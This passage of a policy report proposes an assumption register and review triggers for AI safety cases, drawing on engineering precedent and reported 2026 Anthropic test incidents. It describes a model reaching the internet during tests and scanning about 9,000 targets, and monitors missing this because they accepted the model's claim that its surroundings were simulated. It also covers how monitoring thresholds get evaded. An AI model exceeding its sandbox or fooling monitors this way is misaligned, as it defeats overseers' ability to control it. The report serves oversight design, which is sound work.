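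thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises which many people had relied on when making important decisions. The research organisation GovAI is more sympathetic. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

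GovAI is right that an empty threat does little good, as with the drugs that stayed on sale after failed or missing studies. But its argument supports dropping a promise long before a model nears the threshold. When a company drops a promise just as keeping it would become expensive, outsiders can't tell whether the company has learned that the threshold was badly chosen or wants to avoid the expense. Both may be true, and the company's own staff may not know which mattered more.

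This would be easier to judge if developers published the result under both the old limit and the new one. Suppose Calder's team raises its limit from ten solved exercises to fifteen because tutorials for several of the exercises have appeared online, and the agent then solves twelve. If the team reports only that the agent is below the limit, the safety case will read exactly like January's. Readers could decide whether the tutorials account for the difference if the team also reported that the agent would have failed the old limit and explained why it changed the limit. California partly addresses this by requiring companies to publish their reasons for material changes, but a company can give its reasons without disclosing which models would have exceeded the old limit.

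### Reviews by outsiders

Outside reviewers can check the judgements that these rules leave to developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Two careful groups with access to much the same evidence can therefore agree about the level of risk but disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, which is a good reason not to leave that decision to one group.

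METR had extensive access to unpublished information for this review, and it could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything from the text. An earlier review, published on October 20, had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude, though a model is not an impartial judge of how dangerous it is.

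The November review came out 16 weeks after the date it assessed. Outside reviewers who publish that late can correct the record and influence the next report, but they can't shorten the delay for models already in use. OpenAI's newer arrangement, announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, may be faster. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for settling disputes.

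The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro raises the question of how long the case's conclusion should stand. The case relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. DeepMind is trying to build many of the abilities tested, and the case will no longer hold once it succeeds. That may happen with the next model or with better tools for the present one, so an expiry date could come much too late. It would be better to name the behaviour that would invalidate the case, as the reviewers propose. For example, if Gemini disabled a monitor during ordinary use, DeepMind would have to reopen the case regardless of the last test scores.

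In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposed that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the assumptions behind them change. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking meant to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Unlike a drug approval that expires after one or five years, an audit's conclusions would end in the second week if the model were updated then.

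A lapse of this kind takes the decision about whether a change matters away from the people who approved the system only if the auditor can see the change. An auditor who visits once a year would learn of the update from the developer, who would again be judging whether it mattered. The developer must also lose something when the audit's conclusion lapses. If customers, insurers and regulators treat a model with a lapsed audit the same as one with a current audit, the developer has no reason to return promptly to the auditor.

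## Review triggers for AI safety cases

Under most existing rules, the developer decides whether a change matters, and a released model can keep running while its reassessment is overdue. A company can close both gaps in its own safety cases by specifying in advance which events reopen a case, who then decides, and what happens if nobody does. The review triggers described here are this report's own proposal, and nobody has tested them as a set, although most of them come from older work in planning and engineering.

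Research on AI so far offers little guidance on when to review a safety case. Buhl and colleagues (2024) called for work on when and how developers should update safety cases after deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines each stage from planning to mitigation but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the survey manageable.

### Forerunners

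The research organisation RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army's long-range plans. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that planners first list a plan's assumptions and work out which could fail within the planning period. They then act to keep those assumptions true, prepare for their failure, and choose "signposts". A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail.

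Shell, for example, was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, on the assumption that gas prices would hold. Prices could collapse if Western Europe started buying much more Soviet gas, so Shell's planners listed the Soviet politicians and economists who might lead an opening to the West. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who was on the list, brought one of the listed economists to Moscow as his chief adviser. The planners could treat that appointment as a warning that gas prices might fall. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove their method works.

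*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) applied the idea to safety engineering. Each indicator specifies the assumption it tracks, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if the assumption has failed. Leveson asks whether an assumption could fail during the system's life, not how likely that is, because engineers' estimates of likelihood can be badly wrong. Boeing expected one type of battery problem on its 787 once in ten million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. Leveson also wants organisations to prepare their response before an assumption fails, so that people find it harder to deny the problem. She suggests that an independent body may need to do the monitoring.

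Leveson argues mostly from past accidents, but other researchers tried a structured search based on Leveson's methods at a drinking water plant. The search produced 43 warning signs, only six of which the plant's experienced staff were already using, and the plant adopted 14. The trial did not measure whether the plant became safer.

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed safety cases that engineers keep current throughout a system's life. Two of them later defined an indicator more exactly in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, as a metric with a threshold over a stated amount of use, such as at most one aircraft leaving the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, contrast updating safety cases in this way with traditional practice, in which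 an argument that needs updating after the system enters service is considered to have been invalid from the start. Where people think that way, updating the argument means admitting an error, so the person who approved the original has a reason to avoid it.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, comes closest to the register proposed here. For each condition engineers monitor, it calls for the assumption, the signal, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and the authority responsible for resolving the problem. The proposed register adds a default action for missed deadlines, bars whoever approved the case from making the decision, and gives an outsider the right to reopen it.

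### Calder's assumption register

Suppose Calder, the invented payments company, had written an assumption register along with January's safety case. The owner of each row would watch its indicator and open a review when it reached the threshold. The head of internal audit would then decide whether the safety case still held. In "restricted mode", the agent can suggest code but cannot run programs or change files.

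| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Deadline | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ability | Supplier's version number, list of the agent's tools, and a monthly retest on fifty exercises | A new version or tool, or seven exercises solved | Security test lead | 10 working days | Restricted mode |
| Adequate testing effort | Monthly search for new prompting methods, which testers try on the agent | Seven exercises solved with a new method | Outside testing firm | 10 working days | Restricted mode |
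| Same behaviour in tests as in use | Quarterly score on exercises disguised as routine work | Five more solved than in the ordinary version | Outside testing firm | 20 working days | Restricted mode |
| Isolated test environment | Probe that tries to reach the internet and live systems before and during each test | One successful connection | Infrastructure security lead | Before the next test | Tests stay off, and scores since the last clean probe no longer count |
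| Fixed permissions | Daily automatic comparison with January's list | Any difference | Access manager | 2 working days | Software restores January's permissions |
| Training as described | Supplier's written confirmation each quarter | A correction, or no confirmation | Contract manager | 20 working days | Restricted mode |

One successful connection is enough to open a review because a properly isolated machine should never make one. Retest scores vary by chance, so they need a looser limit. An agent that still has a 6% chance of solving each exercise will solve seven or more in about 3% of retests, while an agent whose chance has doubled to 12% will do so in 39%. A limit of seven is a compromise between the limits of five and nine discussed earlier.

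The first row needs both a version number and a retest because suppliers may change a model without notice (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). A company that holds its own models can use a stronger method. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* attaches each safety claim to a cryptographic fingerprint of the model it describes and automatically blocks any deployment that lacks the required claims.

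The last row is the weakest, because Calder will learn of a fault in the training only after the supplier discovers it and chooses to report it.

Restricted mode also needs its own short safety case, which Calder should write in January. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against treating a reduced mode as normal operation with lower performance. For example, removing the agent's ability to edit files protects very little if engineers paste its suggestions into live systems without reading them.

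### Five kinds of trigger

Most of the thresholds in the register respond to a changed condition, such as a new model or a new permission. These triggers address changes that would otherwise go unnoticed. An engineer who gives the agent a permission may never have heard of the safety case, but the daily comparison will find the change. Few changes need a full review. A small change may only require repeating the tests it affects, whereas a new model would require re-examining most of the case.

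An incident should reopen the whole safety case, including parts that seem unrelated. OpenAI's partial repair in July, which lasted about a day, shows the danger of fixing only what broke. At Calder, incidents would include near misses, such as the agent trying to log in to a live server and being stopped by a password. A serious incident at another company that uses the same model would also count. A similar rule would have required AISI to look at its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

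An expiry date triggers a review even when nobody has noticed a broken assumption. If each of Calder's six assumptions has the illustrative 3% chance of failing each month, the chance that all six hold for three months is 58%, which is a reason for the safety case to expire every quarter. An expiry review is also a good time to revisit concerns about the future. *Defeater Cards* (2026) notes that current methods usually lack a way to return to speculative defeaters, and proposes recording the event that would activate each one. Calder might record the concern that engineers will stop checking the agent's code once it is nearly always right, and assess each quarter how carefully they are checking it.

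Small signals can also accumulate. Dewar and colleagues discuss the assumption that the United States would remain the world's policeman. If the United Nations stepped into one conflict instead, or even into three of the next four, that would not clearly refute the assumption, so planners have to judge supporting and opposing instances together. Calder's minor alerts could include refused commands, odd network requests and retest scores of five or six, just under the limit. Several of these in a month would justify a review, even though none would alone.

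Finally, a named outsider should be able to reopen the case. Calder could appoint a security engineer from another company who may demand one review a quarter without having to prove that anything is wrong. The head of internal audit would have to answer in writing. The outsider would need to see the register and a log of all changes, because reviewers can't question changes they don't know about, as happened when the FAA's engineers were unaware of a version of MCAS. Dewar and colleagues think that outsiders may be better than an organisation's members at imagining what could change, although finding its existing assumptions takes inside knowledge.

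### Reasons for the design

The head of engineering signed January's safety case, so someone else decides whether it still holds. In Boulding, Morgan and Staelin's experiment, bringing in a new decision-maker was the most effective remedy. At Calder, that person could be the head of internal audit, who did not approve the agent and whose bonus should not depend on how much code the agent ships.

Calder sets its limits in January, before it has any results to explain. Bowen found that having a standard helps people respond to disappointing results, although Liang found that a limit can encourage them to continue after a narrow miss. Calder's limits are less likely to have that effect because crossing one only opens a review, and a score just under the limit still counts as a minor alert.

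Pooling the minor alerts guards against the mistake in the fialuridine trials, where investigators explained away each illness separately.

If the review misses its deadline, the January assessment lapses, and nobody at Calder may cite it for any purpose, including the second team's request for access to payment records. Without a lapse, the assessment would stay in force however late the review was, as American drug approvals did while required studies ran late. But a lapse achieves little if renewal is a formality, as it seems to have been for Translarna, so Calder should renew the assessment only after someone has measured every indicator again.

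### Working out a threshold

Suppose harmless minor alerts average 0.5 a month, and three or more in a month open a review. If the alerts arrive independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting random events. The chance of at most two in a month is

e^-0.5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.986.

Calder would therefore hold a false review in about 1.4% of months, or roughly once in six years. If the agent changes and the true rate rises to three alerts a month, the trigger has a 58% chance of firing within one month and an 82% chance of firing within two.

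| Alerts that open a review | False reviews, one trigger | Fires within one month of the change | Fires within two months | At least one false review, ten triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% of months | 80% | 96% | 61% of months |
| 3 | 1.4% of months | 58% | 82% | 13% of months |
| 4 | 0.2% of months | 35% | 58% | 1.7% of months |

With ten independent triggers, each set at three alerts, Calder would average fewer than two false reviews a year. At $20,000 per review, these would cost about $35,000 a year, which seems reasonable for a company that could lose $2 million in one incident. Lowering the limit to two alerts would detect the change sooner, but more than half of months would include a false review.

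A limit of three is much worse at detecting slow change. If the true rate only doubles, to one alert a month, the trigger has about a 39% chance of firing within six months, and its chance of a false alarm over the same period is 8%. A single count over the whole six months, with a limit of seven, is just as likely to detect the doubling and has only about a 3% chance of a false alarm, but Calder may have to wait most of the six months for it to fire. Calder could run both counts, one for sudden changes and one for slow ones.

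The average of 0.5 alerts a month is also an estimate. If Calder bases it on six months in which it saw three alerts, the true average could plausibly be from 0.1 to 1.5. At the upper end, an unchanged agent would trigger a false review in nearly one month in five. Calder may need to adjust the limit once it has a year of data, and should set the date for that adjustment in advance.

Alerts also often share a cause, as did most of the actions that AISI recorded. At Calder, a single faulty exercise could produce three alerts in an afternoon. Counting at most one alert per agent run reduces this problem without requiring anyone to judge which alerts belong together. Serious alerts would still count as incidents.

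### How staff could defeat the triggers

Staff can keep a count low by classifying alerts as too trivial to include, much as the bank employees in McNamara, Moon and Bromiley's study avoided downgrading borrowers. If Calder's security team leaves out half of the alerts, a true rate of three a month is recorded as 1.5, and the chance that the trigger fires within a month falls from 58% to 19%.

Software should therefore count the alerts before anyone classifies them. The named outsider can also re-examine a random sample of the alerts staff dismissed. If 30% of a large set of dismissals were wrong, a sample of ten will include at least one error 97% of the time. A missing reading should count as a crossed threshold, so that nobody gains by letting a probe or a retest lapse. Staff could still choose easy tests that produce no alerts. An outside testing firm may choose harder ones, but it also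 wants Calder to hire it again, and no known countermeasure fully solves this problem.

Reviewers also get tired, especially when most reviews find nothing. Leveson reports that the space shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before the loss of Columbia, and that none of them helped to predict it. Calder can limit the number of triggers, because with forty instead of ten it would hold at least one false review in 44% of months. It can also plant a few fake alerts each year and record how many the reviewers investigate properly. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a related idea from earlier research, in which extra monitors check whether the safety indicators themselves deserve confidence.

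Review time is another useful indicator. Leveson warned that if safety approvals in the shuttle programme became too slow, engineers would start to work around them. Calder could use planted alerts and review times to tell when its reviewers were tired, but neither would make them more attentive. Rotating reviewers might help, though there seems to be no good evidence that it does for this kind of work.

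People can also change thresholds without announcing it. Before the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, someone turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, probably to save money. The plant then raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed the early warning. A reset at Calder could look much more innocent. If minor alerts rose to one a month, an analyst might treat that as the new normal rate and raise the limit from three alerts to four to keep false reviews near 2% of months. If the rate later reached three a month, the trigger would have only a 35% chance of firing in a given month.

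Calder can prevent this by measuring against January's rate, keeping every old version of the register, and treating any loosening of a limit as a changed condition that triggers a review. For a year after a change, it should report results under both the old and new limits. Staff could tighten a limit without permission. These rules make a reset visible, but they can't stop senior managers from openly loosening a limit because it has become inconvenient.

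Nobody can monitor an assumption that isn't in the register. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had not expected to fail or had "forgotten" they were making. Calder's register, for example, has no row for how many copies of the agent run at once.

Dewar and colleagues' work for the Army suggests a way to find some of these gaps. They asked experts to imagine waking after thirty years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing what the Army's job had become. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter most. Calder could ask outsiders to imagine returning after a year and to put ten questions to the company before judging whether the agent was still safe. Someone might well ask whether there was still only one copy of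 the agent.

Incidents and the outsider's challenges can also reopen the case without matching any row in the register, since there is no known way to show that a list of assumptions is complete. After an incident that the register did not anticipate, Calder should add the missing assumption and find out why nobody had listed it, as Leveson recommends. Even a complete list would not be enough if decision-makers used a different one. Years before the Challenger accident, engineers disproved the assumption that the two rubber seals in each joint would fail independently, but Leveson reports that nobody recorded this in the database at the centre where officials made the launch decision.

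### Anthropic's incidents with a register in place

It is easy to design an assumption register that would have caught a known failure. Anthropic's 2026 incidents are a somewhat fairer test because the company had already written down the isolation assumption in its instructions to Claude, but had no check on whether it was true.

If the register's isolation row had been in place, a probe would have tried to reach an outside address from the practice machine before the January test. Because the connection would have succeeded, the test would not have started. Detection could have taken minutes instead of at least six months, and all four incidents could have been avoided.

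This depends on someone running the probe on machines that Irregular, the outside firm, built. Leveson warns that when two groups control the same process, each may assume the other is doing the checking. The row would therefore need one named owner with the right to test the partner's machines. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

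If the route had opened only after the test began, a monitor would still have had time to find it. Anthropic reports that the runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in one the model scanned about 9,000 targets. The monitor would have to watch the network traffic instead of the model's account of events. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning after a run, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

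The register could not have shortened the first revision delay, because Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found signs of internet access. It might have shortened the six weeks that Anthropic took to withdraw its first explanation. Anthropic was still discussing an outside investigation with METR on July 30. An outside investigator named in advance could have started that week and asked what evidence, apart from Claude's own statements, showed that Claude believed it was in a simulation. The researchers would still have needed time for their experiments, but Anthropic could have called the cause unknown until they finished.

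A register of assumptions would probably not have exposed the weakness in Anthropic's tests for misalignment any sooner. Anthropic could have listed the assumption that those tests would reveal severe misbehaviour, but any indicator that it was false would have depended on someone thinking of the right exercise. Nobody had, so the incident itself would have been the first trigger for reviewing that assumption.
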